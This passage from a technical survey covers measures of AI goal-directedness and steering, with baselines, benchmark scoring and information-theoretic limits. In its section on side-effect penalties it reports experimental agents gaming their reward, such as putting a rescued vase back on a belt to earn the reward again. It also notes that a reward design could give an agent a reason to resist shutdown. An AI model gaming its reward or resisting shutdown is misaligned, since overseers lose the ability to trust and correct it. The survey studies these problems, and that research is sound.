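Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence*, tries to exclude noise by counting only outcomes that are both rare under the baseline and valid. Validity depends on the domain. It might mean that a physical process is possible, that an organism survives, that a sentence makes sense or that a program runs correctly. Let V be a set of valid outcomes with a small total probability δ under the baseline, which Chattopadhyay calls the passive law. The rare-valid lift is

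I = (p(V) − δ) / δ

where p(V) is the probability of V when the system acts. This is the ordinary lift minus one, so that a system that changes nothing scores zero. The largest possible value is (1 − δ)/δ, for a system that always lands in V.

Suppose only the last bay is valid, so δ = 1/700. The agent that always reaches it scores 699, the one with the unreliable motor 349.5 and the random pusher 86.5. The order is now right, but noise still gets a positive score, because scrambling a stable world makes almost every rare outcome more likely. Validity therefore only partly keeps the measure from rewarding noise, although Chattopadhyay writes that it does so. The share of the maximum score that noise can get shrinks as the number of possible outcomes grows. With a million bays, the random pusher would make the last bay about 100 times as likely, while an agent that always reached it would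 make it about 100 million times as likely.

Chattopadhyay proves that a system can't achieve lift without moving the whole distribution away from the baseline. To see why, sort the outcomes into V and the rest. The KL divergence then splits into three parts:

KL(p ‖ q) = d + p(V) · KL(within V) + (1 − p(V)) · KL(within the rest)

d = p(V) log₂ [p(V) / δ] + (1 − p(V)) log₂ [(1 − p(V)) / (1 − δ)]

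Here d compares only how often each policy lands in V. The other two parts compare how the outcomes are distributed inside each group. KL divergence is never negative, so the total is at least d, and d is positive whenever p(V) differs from δ.

A high KL divergence doesn't imply that an agent reaches the last bay. An agent that always moves the trolley to the second bay has a divergence of 9.45 bits but never reaches the last one. The split also shows where the random pusher's 5.27 bits come from. Only 0.64 of them belong to d, and the other 4.63 come from shuffling the trolley among the seven bays that don't count. For the agent that always reaches the last bay, d is the full 9.45 bits. An evaluator who has a validity criterion might do better to report d than the lift, since noise adds much less to d.

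### Does high lift require knowing the target?

The paper's main theorem is about a system that plans with an internal model of the world, including itself. The model marks some futures as worth aiming for. Its fidelity Φ is the share of V, weighted by baseline probability, that it has marked. Chattopadhyay makes two assumptions: the system can make a marked valid future at most α times as likely, and it doesn't make any unmarked valid future more likely. Then

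I ≤ (α − 1) · Φ

The marked part of V has baseline probability δΦ and grows at most α-fold, and the unmarked part has baseline probability δ(1 − Φ) and doesn't grow. So p(V) is at most αδΦ + δ(1 − Φ), and subtracting δ and dividing by δ gives the bound. For example, if the system can multiply probabilities by at most 100 and achieves a lift of 50, its model must have marked at least 50/99 of V, or about half.

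Conversely, a companion theorem shows that if the model has marked 90% of V and some policy makes each marked valid future at least 100 times as likely, the lift is at least 89, even if the unmarked valid futures never happen. Both theorems describe the lift inside the system's own model, but the system still has to carry out the plan in the real world.

The first theorem depends heavily on its second assumption. The random pusher has no model and marks nothing, so Φ = 0 and the theorem would allow it no positive lift. Its lift is nevertheless 86.5, because it makes an unmarked valid outcome more likely, which violates the assumption. The theorem therefore shows that a system which makes only the futures it has identified more likely must have identified them. This is weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that high lift can't come from randomness alone.

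Fidelity is also a limited kind of accuracy. A model that marks every possible future has Φ = 1, but it loses amplification because probabilities must add up to one. An agent that spreads its efforts evenly over bays two to eight, which together have a baseline probability of 0.01, can make each at most 100 times as likely. If it knows that only the last bay counts, it can make that bay 700 times as likely.

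### The figures for GPT-5 and human writers

Chattopadhyay applies the measure to people and language models as writers of English. The calculation for an expert human needs two counts. One is an earlier estimate that there are about 5 × 10²¹ interpretable English sentences of 3 to 20 words. The other is the number of sentences of high literary or intellectual quality, which Chattopadhyay puts at 10⁷ by assuming 2,000 great long works with 5,000 sentences each. The baseline picks uniformly among the interpretable sentences, so it hits a fine one with probability 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. The expert is assumed to hit one every time. The lift is then

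5 × 10²¹ / 10⁷ = 5 × 10¹⁴

(At this size, subtracting one makes no difference.) Since we assume the expert succeeds, the result is the ratio of the two counts and doesn't measure anyone's writing.

For OpenAI's GPT-5, Chattopadhyay multiplies the human figure by a correction based on the entropy rate of text, the average uncertainty about the next character given the ones before it. The estimates are 0.77 bits per character for 4,341 texts from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and 0.74 bits for 197 long pieces of prose by GPT-5. The gap of 0.03 bits per character adds up to 3 bits over a 100-character sentence, so the correction is 2⁻³, or one eighth, and GPT-5's lift is 6.25 × 10¹³. The table shows what happens if one input changes at a time.

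| Input changed | Expert human | GPT-5 | Implied chance that GPT-5 writes a fine sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 6.25 × 10¹³ | 1/8 |
| 10⁶ fine sentences | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 6.25 × 10¹⁴ | 1/8 |
| 10⁸ fine sentences | 5 × 10¹³ | 6.25 × 10¹² | 1/8 |
| Median entropy rates (gap of 0.04) | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 1/16 |
| Sentences of 200 characters | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 7.8 × 10¹² | 1/64 |
| No gap | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
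| GPT-5 ahead by 0.03 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 8 |

Chattopadhyay treats 10⁶ to 10⁸ as the plausible range for the number of fine sentences. Across that range, both figures change a hundredfold, far more than the eightfold difference between them. The count cancels out when human and machine are compared, so the comparison depends only on the entropy rates.

The bottom row of the table gives GPT-5 a probability of 8, which is impossible. Any text above 0.77 bits per character also gets a probability above 1, since the expert's chance is already 1. Letters and spaces typed at random have 4.75 bits per character, and the correction would multiply their score by about 10¹²⁰. The definition of rare-valid lift would give this gibberish no credit, but the correction doesn't account for validity.

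Individual texts differ much more than the averages do, with standard deviations of 0.12 bits for the Gutenberg texts and 0.08 for GPT-5's. By this formula, a book one standard deviation below the human average would be 4,096 times less likely than the average book to offer a fine sentence, which seems absurd. Chattopadhyay describes the results as order-of-magnitude estimates that leave out an unknown correction for short texts. Even as rough estimates, they can't support a ranking of GPT-5 and human writers.

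The paper also describes a more direct test that wouldn't have this problem. An evaluator would collect many outputs from the system, find each one's probability under a simpler baseline model, and check whether it is valid using a trained classifier, or for programs, possibly a set of tests. Chattopadhyay predicts that the score would peak when temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words, is at a medium level. Low temperatures should produce valid but generic text, and high temperatures unusual but often nonsensical text.

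### Looking for a goal in the actions

MacDermott and colleagues take a different route. Their measure of how well a goal predicts a system's actions, called maximum entropy goal-directedness, has to allow for imperfect agents, since otherwise a single mistake would count as proof that the system has no such goal. For every level of success an agent could have, they take the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is only one decision, these policies have the form

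π_β(a | s) = e^(β·u(s, a)) / Σ e^(β·u(s, a′))

where u(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in state s, and the sum runs over all available actions a′. The number β expresses competence. At β = 0 the predicted agent chooses at random, and as β grows it picks the best action more and more reliably. The score uses whichever β predicts the real system best:

score = max over β of the average of [ln π_β(a | s) − ln (1 / number of actions)]

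In the example of the mouse with cheese to its left or right, the utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The mouse goes the right way 80% of the time. The best prediction also puts the chance at 80%, which requires e^(2β) = 4, so β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for random guessing. The difference is 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or the 0.28 bits given earlier. For a mouse that never errs, the best β is infinite, the prediction is perfect and the score is the maximum of 0.69 nats.

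Choosing the best β also makes the unit of utility irrelevant. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the value of cheese would improve the prediction for a perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018, as if the mouse had become more goal-directed. When β is free to vary, the doubling only halves the best β.

This removes the noise problem. An agent that picks each of its actions with equal probability scores exactly zero for every goal, because no prediction of its actions can beat a uniform guess. The random pusher's score drops from 5.27 bits to 0.

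### Pattern and effect

The score depends on the pattern of a system's actions and hardly at all on what they achieve, as with the mouse whose cheese a cat usually snatches. An agent that always chooses the last bay for the trolley scores 3 bits, the maximum with eight options, even if its motor works only once in a million attempts, because a larger β offsets the smaller expected effect of its choice.

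If the motor never works, the score drops to zero. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, since every policy then has the same expected utility and knowing the goal doesn't help predict what the system does. The score therefore jumps from zero to its maximum as soon as the agent has any influence. An agent that always chooses to leave the trolley in the first bay also scores 3 bits, although the outcome is nearly the same as if nobody had acted.

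This makes the measure useful for noticing that a weak system is trying to do something, perhaps before it has the means to succeed.

Experiments in a small simulated world gave results in line with this. MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to walk to a goal square past a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to three, the score of a perfect agent for that goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8 nats. More policies do well on an easier goal, so reaching it is weaker evidence of trying. (With four squares the score rose slightly, to 18.9.)

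The score is also very sensitive to random mistakes. An agent that moved at random on a tenth of its turns scored only 2.4 nats for the one-square goal. This is probably because, in the model, a competent agent avoids serious errors more than minor ones, whereas random mistakes are as common beside the cliff as anywhere else.

### Searching over possible goals

When the evaluator cannot name a goal, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. For instance, an evaluator might suspect that a content recommender is trying to change its users' preferences, but not know in which direction. The evaluator then only needs to name those preferences as the target and take the highest score over all utility functions defined on them.

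In the grid world, a small neural network represented the possible utility functions, and the search adjusted it to fit the agent's behaviour. For perfect agents, the scores stayed between 32 and 35 nats whatever the size of the goal, because the agent always walked to the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal fitted that behaviour well. For the agent that erred on a tenth of its turns, the search found a goal that scored 26.1 nats, while the goal the agent was built to pursue scored 2.4. A high score therefore shows that some goal in the class fits the behaviour, but that goal may not be the real one. The search can also miss the best-fitting goal, so its result is a lower bound on the highest possible score. For a perfect agent with a one-square goal, it found 34.3 nats, although the true goal scores 37.8.

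The evaluator doesn't have to look far ahead to find evidence. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system's score for tomorrow's variables is at least as high as its score for next week's.

The harder choice is how wide to make the class of candidate goals, and the score can depend heavily on it. In the shelf example, one agent always goes one shelf to the right of the package. If the candidate goals concern only whether the package arrives, this agent scores 0.19 bits, because it fails every time. If they may also concern where the agent goes relative to the package, it scores 3 bits. A blind agent that always goes to the first shelf scores zero with the narrower class, but 3 bits if the goals may concern where it ends up. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, in the extreme case, any system without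 randomness is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions. They say we would learn little from computing a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

One remedy is to test goal-based explanations against a stronger alternative than chance. *Agents and Devices* (2018) compares the best explanation of behaviour by a goal with the best explanation by a mechanical rule that maps inputs to actions, and computes the probability that the system is an agent rather than a device. A rule such as "always go to the first shelf" explains the blind agent's behaviour as well as any goal does, so the regularity of that behaviour would no longer count as strong evidence for a goal. The paper calls the probability subjective because it depends on the observer's prior beliefs.

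Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the single best goal with a distribution over goals. They draw a reward function at random and work out a near-optimal policy for it. A policy's score is the probability that this procedure produces it, divided by its probability when policies are drawn at random. Since these probabilities are hard to calculate, Xu and Rivera train a classifier to distinguish reward-driven policies from random ones. In random environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether a policy tended to stay where it was, which reward-driven policies did less often. With this method, the evaluator no longer has to search for a goal but has to decide beforehand how likely each goal is.

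Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective. Some of their examples seem less damaging than others. They point out that in a maze without cheese, wandering about looks the same as searching for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives both a score of zero, which is reasonable, since a mouse can't steer towards cheese that doesn't exist. Rajcic and Søgaard also imagine a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. The score is zero here too because, as in the maze, every policy has the same expected utility.

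Their objection about how finely to distinguish goals is stronger. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or secure it for later. An evaluator often can't tell these goals apart from behaviour in one maze, and has to decide which of them to distinguish. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only describes how well a formal model fits a system. The shelf example supports this, since the same behaviour scores 0.19 or 3 bits depending on the class of goals. But a score can still be reproducible once the evaluator has stated the class.

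*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* shows what a narrow class of candidate goals can miss. The researchers tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in grids with a goal square. When they added a useless key, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. In a grid with two equally short paths, the agent collected a key placed on one of them in 67.3% of runs. If it would otherwise have split evenly between the paths, that preference is worth about 0.09 bits per run. An evaluator whose only candidate goal was reaching the goal square would have given the preference no score, because both paths were optimal.

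### What the evaluator still has to supply

Both repairs require the evaluator to specify part of what they hoped to leave unspecified. Rare-valid lift needs a validity criterion, which can be much looser than a goal. For example, an evaluator can check that a program runs correctly without specifying what the program should be for. But a looser criterion counts more outcomes that the system never aimed at, and if "valid" means "successful", the measure is just the lift of a task score. Maximum entropy goal-directedness needs a class of candidate goals, or at least a list of variables that the goals may concern, and it can miss a goal that concerns anything else.

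## What should the system be compared with?

The evaluator also has to supply a baseline policy, which can range from doing nothing to doing what a skilled person would do.

### Doing nothing

Inaction is the obvious baseline for measuring everything a system changes. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) describes the purpose of a baseline policy as filtering out outcomes that the agent didn't cause. If a storm breaks a window while an agent is working, the window would have broken without the agent too.

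"Doing nothing" can mean two things. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that nobody ever turned on, while later researchers usually let the agent run but have it choose, at every step, an action that has no effect. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that the two can differ because an agent's mere presence may influence its surroundings. For instance, employees might stop checking invoices once they know an AI is checking them.

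Some systems have no neutral action. If an agent is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably causes a crash. Any driver who stays on the road makes a large difference compared with doing nothing, so this baseline hardly distinguishes good drivers from mediocre ones.

Doing nothing doesn't always score zero on a task either. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service requests under a company's rules. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that returns immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. It passes because the right response to some requests, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, is to refuse, and the test mainly checks the state of the customer database. An agent that correctly refuses the refund leaves the database as an idle agent would, so its steering of the database's state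 is zero even though it did its job.

### Lessons from side-effect penalties

Much of what researchers know about baselines comes from attempts to train agents that avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent at each step

reward − β · d(current state, baseline state)

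where d measures how far the world has moved from the baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty. They tested three baseline states in small grid worlds.

The simplest baseline was the starting state. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. Eating the sushi can't be undone, so the world no longer matches its starting state, and the agent is penalized for a change it didn't cause. With two of the three distance measures, the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt to avoid the penalty.

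Comparing the world with what it would be now if the agent had never acted solved this problem but created another. In a second test world, a vase is about to fall off a belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. With five of eight versions of the penalty, the agent removed the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt.

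The third baseline, stepwise inaction, adapts an idea by Alexander Turner and two colleagues. It is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted as it did until now but skipped its latest action. This baseline penalizes the agent only once for each change, and with it the agent left the sushi alone and the rescued vase where it was. To catch delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues also simulate what would follow if the agent stopped acting. Otherwise an agent could put a vase on the belt without penalty, because by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase.

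Stepwise inaction also gives odd results. On a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so an agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, writing as Vika, 2020) adds the case of a car that has accelerated towards a red light while a pedestrian is crossing. The agent is penalized for the coming collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes. After that, running the light is the default, so braking counts as a deviation. Armstrong objected in the discussion that the stepwise penalty is also inconsistent over time.

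Vika proposed returning to the baseline of inaction from the start, and using the reward to discourage the agent from undoing its work. The agent would be rewarded for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for removing it. Lindner and colleagues replied that such a reward might be large enough to make the agent ignore other side effects. It would also give the agent a reason to resist being shut down, and some tasks have no clear point of completion. They concluded that the field still needed a new baseline.

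An evaluator who doesn't train the system on the score needn't worry about these incentives, but the same errors would still distort the score. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent would get credit for the eaten sushi. With stepwise inaction, braking at a red light would count as steering, but driving through it would not. Of the three baselines, only inaction from the start matches the controlled experiment, because it replaces the policy for the whole run.

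### Acting at random

A random agent is the usual alternative to inaction, but it often has much the same effect. A program that types random letters and spaces has a chance of about 1 in 200 trillion of producing any particular ten-character command. Most of what it types does nothing, so almost any competent agent scores high against it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* rejects random play as a reference value because its effects depend on the environment. Random actions would hardly affect the world in Minecraft, the paper's example, but could do great damage in other environments.

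The evaluator also has to decide which options the random chooser picks from. In *SocialGym* (2026), a set of games that tests the social skills of language models, the random player first picks a type of action and then, if that type has many variants, picks one of them. A player that chooses randomly among legal moves is a stronger opponent than one that types at random, but it is still weak. In a strategy game from *RuleSmith* (2026), two small language models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, both won every game against random legal play, so comparing them with this baseline doesn't reveal which is better.

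Random play is very hard to beat in a few games, such as rock-paper-scissors, where no strategy does better than break even against an opponent who picks at random. In the family of games that includes rock-paper-scissors, *SocialGym* puts the median model only 10 points above the random player on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. By the usual formula, that is an expected score of about 51%. In games with hidden roles, the lead is 205 points, which gives an expected score of about 76%.

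### Habits and information

A language-model agent differs from a random typist in two ways. It has habits, such as writing valid commands, and it responds to the situation. The KL divergence between its actions and random ones is exactly the sum of two terms, one for each difference.

Write π(a | x) for the tested policy and r(a) for the random one. Let π̄(a) be how often the system takes action a over all states:

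π̄(a) = Σ p(x) · π(a | x)

This defines the blurred policy, which takes each action as often as the system does but without regard to the state. For any state and action,

log₂ [π(a | x) / r(a)] = log₂ [π(a | x) / π̄(a)] + log₂ [π̄(a) / r(a)]

because π̄(a) cancels. Now average each term over the states and actions that occur when the system acts. The left side becomes the average KL divergence of the system's actions from random ones. The first term on the right becomes H(A) − H(A | X), which is the mutual information. The last term doesn't involve the state, and its average is the KL divergence of the blurred policy from the random one. So

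average KL(π(· | x) ‖ r) = I(X; A) + KL(π̄ ‖ r)

In the shelf example, the sighted agent visits all shelves equally often, so it has no habits and its 2.11 bits are all information. An agent that always goes to shelf 1 has no information, but its habit contributes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Its actions therefore differ more from the random chooser's than the sighted agent's do. But it fetches the package one time in 8, like the random chooser, so its steering on success is zero.

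When the actions are text, an agent's habits can add far more to its measured difference from the random typist than the information it uses. An agent that sends the same 100-character message in every run differs from the random typist by 475 bits, even if it has observed nothing.

The identity also holds with any other blind policy in place of r. The habit term is never negative, and it is zero only if r equals the blurred policy. So of all fixed action distributions, the system's own average is the closest to its behaviour, and the remaining divergence is the mutual information. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) uses this result.

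A baseline can also ignore only part of the state. *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL* (Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2019) trains agents alongside a "default policy" and penalises them for deviating from it. For example, when a simulated body has to reach a target, the default policy can be given the state of the body but not the target, so it learns to walk in general. The agent's divergence from the default policy is then at least as large as the information its actions carry about the target, given the state of the body. An evaluator could similarly compare a language-model agent with one that has the same tools but doesn't know what the user asked for. This would remove most of the credit for merely writing valid commands.

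### Ignorant of the state or of the world

So far, all the shelves were equally likely to hold the package, so no blind habit helped. Now suppose shelf 1 holds the package half the time, and the other seven share the remaining half equally. The random chooser still succeeds one time in eight. The agent that always goes to shelf 1 now succeeds half the time, a lift of 4, although it behaves as before and still gets no information about where the package is in any given run.

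"Uninformed" can therefore mean two things. The random chooser uses no information about this run's state or the world's regularities, such as the popularity of shelf 1, whereas the best blind policy uses the regularities but not the state. Touchette and Lloyd use this kind of blind policy in their theorem on control and information. Compared with the best blind policy, the habit of going to shelf 1 has a lift of only 1.

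The table compares the agent that always chooses shelf 1 with the sighted agent, which still succeeds 7 times in 8 and has evenly spread errors.

| Baseline | Baseline's success rate | Lift of sighted agent | Lift of always shelf 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | infinite | infinite |
| Random chooser | 0.125 | 7 | 4 |
| The agent's own blurred policy | 0.26 (sighted), 0.5 (shelf 1) | 3.3 | 1 |
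| Best blind policy | 0.5 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Older agent, right 6 times in 8 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.67 |
| Person who never errs | 1 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

The sighted agent's actions still differ from random ones by 2.11 bits, but 0.45 bits of that now come from habit, because it goes to shelf 1 more often than to the others. The habit term doesn't measure whether a habit suits the world. Always going to shelf 5 is also a 3-bit habit, but it now succeeds only one time in 14, a lift of 0.57.

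### Using blind baselines in practice

The blurred policy is easy to produce when each run has a single action. The evaluator records the system's actions over many runs and randomly reassigns them among the runs. In *Quantifying causal influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) apply this method to causal influences in general. They cut one link between cause and effect, then give the effect substitute values that have the same frequencies as the cause's values but no connection to the case at hand. They suggest shuffling recorded values as a simple way to obtain the substitutes.

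One of their examples is a vaccine that older people request more often but that often fails to protect them. Shuffling gives out the same number of doses at random, so the comparison measures how much it matters who gets the vaccine. If everybody got it, shuffling would change nothing and the measured influence would be zero, however well the vaccine worked. Similarly, an agent that sends the same fraudulent email to everyone scores zero against its blurred policy, even if many people fall for it.

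Each system also has its own blurred policy, which can make comparisons between systems misleading. Suppose two agents each have a camera that works on half the runs and is always right when it works. When it fails, one agent picks a shelf at random and the other goes to shelf 1. The second succeeds more often, 75% of the time against 56%, but its lift over its blurred policy is lower, at 1.9 against 2.7, because its better guess also raises its baseline. Both agents' success rates are 36 percentage points above those of their blurred policies, which seems a fairer comparison, since they see equally well.

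In longer tasks, the evaluator must choose whether to shuffle each action separately or replay several together from another run. Suppose an agent opens a door by setting two switches to the same position, and tosses a coin to choose which position. The door opens every time if the evaluator replays both settings from another run, but only half the time if the evaluator shuffles each switch separately, which gives the agent credit for coordinating its actions. Janzing and colleagues shuffle separately, because two causes that always agree could otherwise seem to have no influence. In a web browser, a replayed click may also target a button that isn't there.

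The best blind policy is undefined until the evaluator names a goal. It can also be far too strong a baseline. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, and the benchmark's makers released a program that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying human moves. A perfect player would show no steering against that baseline. If a game always starts in the same state and responds to moves in the same way, a fixed list of moves can do as well as a player who observes the game. The evaluator has to vary the environment between runs to put a blind policy at a disadvantage.

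Finding the best blind policy may also take a long search. A quicker substitute is the best policy from a short list. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), a collection of Atari games for testing AI, uses 37 simple agents, including one that plays at random and, for each action, one that only takes that action. It rescales the scores in each game so that the worst of these agents gets 0 and the best gets 1.

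### A weaker model or a person

A weaker model already behaves in most ways like a competent agent, so comparing the system with it shows what the extra ability adds. In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggested replacing the inaction baseline with a trained "dumber" policy to encode what should normally happen. A weaker model is also the natural baseline for a company deciding whether to replace one model with another. But the comparison doesn't measure effects that both models share. If both leave the loading door open, the difference is zero. An evaluator who always uses the previous model as the baseline can also miss a large change that builds up over many small steps.

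The weaker system can be a simple program instead of a language model. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) entered three such programs in board games against pairs of language models. Averaged over ten games, random play scored 0.8%, a set of hand-written rules 10.0% and a search program 44.6%. A language model could therefore look very strong against random play and still struggle against a conventional search program.

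A person is the most familiar comparison, but people differ in skill. Atari researchers usually set random play at 0% and one reference player at 100%. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) calls that player a beginner and puts human world records on the same scale. The median record is about 4,400%, compared with 200% for Rainbow, a well-known AI system of the time. Rainbow was therefore superhuman on a typical game by the usual standard, but far below the best humans. *The Arcade Learning Environment* adds that people often play without trying to maximise their score, and that they bring knowledge from outside the game. Some work has no human baseline because no person could do it, such as answering a million customers at once.

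### Zero points and units in benchmarks

*Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the formula behind the Atari percentages, in which the person serves as the unit:

(agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Researchers still use the reference scores for random play and a human player that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for 26 games. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 points and the human 12.1, so a score of 100 is about 830% of the way from random to human. In Private Eye, the reference scores are 24.9 and 69,571.3, so a score of 100 is only 0.1% of the way. An average over games can therefore depend heavily on a few in which the human happened to do badly.

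Random play works worse as a baseline when it sets the unit as well as the zero point. When *The Arcade Learning Environment* scaled scores by the range that random play produces, learning agents got values in the thousands on Freeway, where random play scores almost nothing, but none got above 1 on Asteroids.

A score that isn't corrected for chance can make an agent look better than it is. *CogArena* (2026), which puts AI agents through psychology experiments, found that a script pressing random valid keys averages 31.31 on the benchmark's composite score. This was after *CogArena* had tightened, replaced or dropped several tests that random responses passed too easily.

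*ARC-AGI-3* mostly uses random play to screen its games. A random policy should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, though the makers tolerate lucky wins on the introductory levels, one of which falls to random play once in 355 tries. The score itself compares the agent with people who are new to the game. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, ranks the people who finished a level by how many actions they took and uses the middle one (the slower of the middle two if the number is even). The score for a level is

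(human's actions / agent's actions)²

with a cap slightly above 1, and an unfinished level scores zero. An agent that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 25%. Official runs stop at about five times the human count, so any finished level earns at least about 4%. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%, which means that it finished at most about an eighth of the levels, with later levels counting for more.

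An agent that finishes every level but always needs five times as many actions as the person would score 4%, which looks like failure. But random play would finish most of the levels less than once in 10,000 tries, so on those levels the agent's lift over random play is more than 10,000, or more than 13 bits.

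## How much information does steering require?

If an agent does better than its own blurred policy, which has the same habits but ignores the state, the advantage must come from information. A short inequality says how large the difference can be. Write p for the distribution of outcomes under the agent and p̄ for the distribution under its blurred policy. Then

KL(p ‖ p̄) ≤ I(X; A)

We can see why by comparing the two policies before the environment responds. State x and action a occur together with probability p(x) · π(a | x) under the agent's policy and p(x) · π̄(a) under the blurred policy. The KL divergence between these distributions equals the mutual information. The environment then turns states and actions into outcomes the same way under both policies. By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, this step can't increase the KL divergence.

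In the shelf example, the blurred policy is the random chooser. The sighted agent with evenly spread errors meets the limit exactly, because both sides of the inequality equal 2.11 bits. The agent that always goes one shelf too far to the right reaches only 0.19 bits, well below its limit of 3 bits. The inequality holds for any outcome variable, so an evaluator who records a different outcome may detect more of the difference between the agent and the blurred policy. If Y were the agent's position relative to the package, the agent that goes one shelf too far would also reach its limit.

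For an agent that never fails, the KL divergence on success is the logarithm of the lift. Each bit of information can then at most double the chance of success. Turning a chance of 1 in 1,000 into a certainty takes almost 10 bits.

### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

An older theorem measures steering by the fall in entropy between the initial state and the outcome. A controller that holds a system near a target has to bring many possible starting states to a few final ones, so it has to reduce entropy, although reducing entropy isn't enough for control. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved that

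H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X; A)

where B is the largest reduction that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. Each bit of information buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond what a blind policy could manage.

The proof that Touchette and Lloyd gave in 2004 looks at one action at a time. Take only the runs in which the agent chose action a. The starting states in those runs have some distribution p(x | a), and the outcomes are the same as if a blind policy had always taken action a from that distribution. No blind policy can reduce entropy by more than B, so

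H(Y | A = a) ≥ H(X | A = a) − B

Averaging over the actions gives H(Y | A) ≥ H(X | A) − B. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) is at least as large as H(Y | A). Therefore

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X | A) + B = I(X; A) + B

In Touchette and Lloyd's simplest example, a controller can flip or leave alone a single bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A blind policy can't make the bit more predictable, so B is zero. A controller that sees the bit can flip every 1 and leave every 0, which removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. If its sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it gets 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

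*Proof Explained* analyses a guessing game in which the limit is looser. A computer draws a string of five bits at random, and a player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it drew. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible. A player who sees none of the bits can always enter 11111, for example, and a player who sees the first few can copy them and fill in the rest with ones.

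| Bits seen | Chance of a match | Final entropy | Reduction | Information the theorem implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/32 | 4.94 bits | 0.06 bits | none |
| 1 | 1/16 | 4.85 bits | 0.15 bits | none |
| 2 | 1/8 | 4.64 bits | 0.36 bits | none |
| 3 | 1/4 | 4.11 bits | 0.89 bits | none |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2.83 bits | 2.17 bits | at least 1.17 bits |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 bits | at least 4 bits |

The last column is the reduction minus B, and B is 1 bit in this game. If the computer drew only 00000 or 11111, with equal chance, a player who always entered 11111 would get the output 00000 every time and remove 1 bit of entropy without seeing anything. B includes this case even though the computer draws from all 32 strings. With all 32, a blind player removes only 0.06 bits.

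Some of the looseness also arises because the proof replaces H(Y | A) with H(Y), which discards what the output reveals about the player's actions. When the player who sees four bits guesses wrong, the output still shows those four bits, and therefore what the player entered. Keeping H(Y | A), which is 1 bit here, raises the implied information from 1.17 to 3 bits. But this requires a record of the player's actions, and an evaluator with that record could probably estimate the mutual information directly.

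### Why the blind policy may choose its start

B has to cover every possible starting distribution, because the theorem would be false if B referred only to the actual one. *Proof Explained* shows this with a harsher game, in which a wrong guess makes the computer output a random string other than 00000. Suppose the computer draws only strings that end in 1, so that X has 4 bits of entropy. A player who sees the first four bits always matches and removes all 4 bits of entropy. The best blind player increases the entropy by 0.95 bits, because nearly every output is random. If B were -0.95, the theorem would limit the first player's reduction to 3.05 bits, which is less than the 4 bits that player removes. The true B is zero, which a blind player achieves when the computer always draws the same string. The theorem then correctly implies that removing 4 bits of entropy requires at least 4 bits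 of information.

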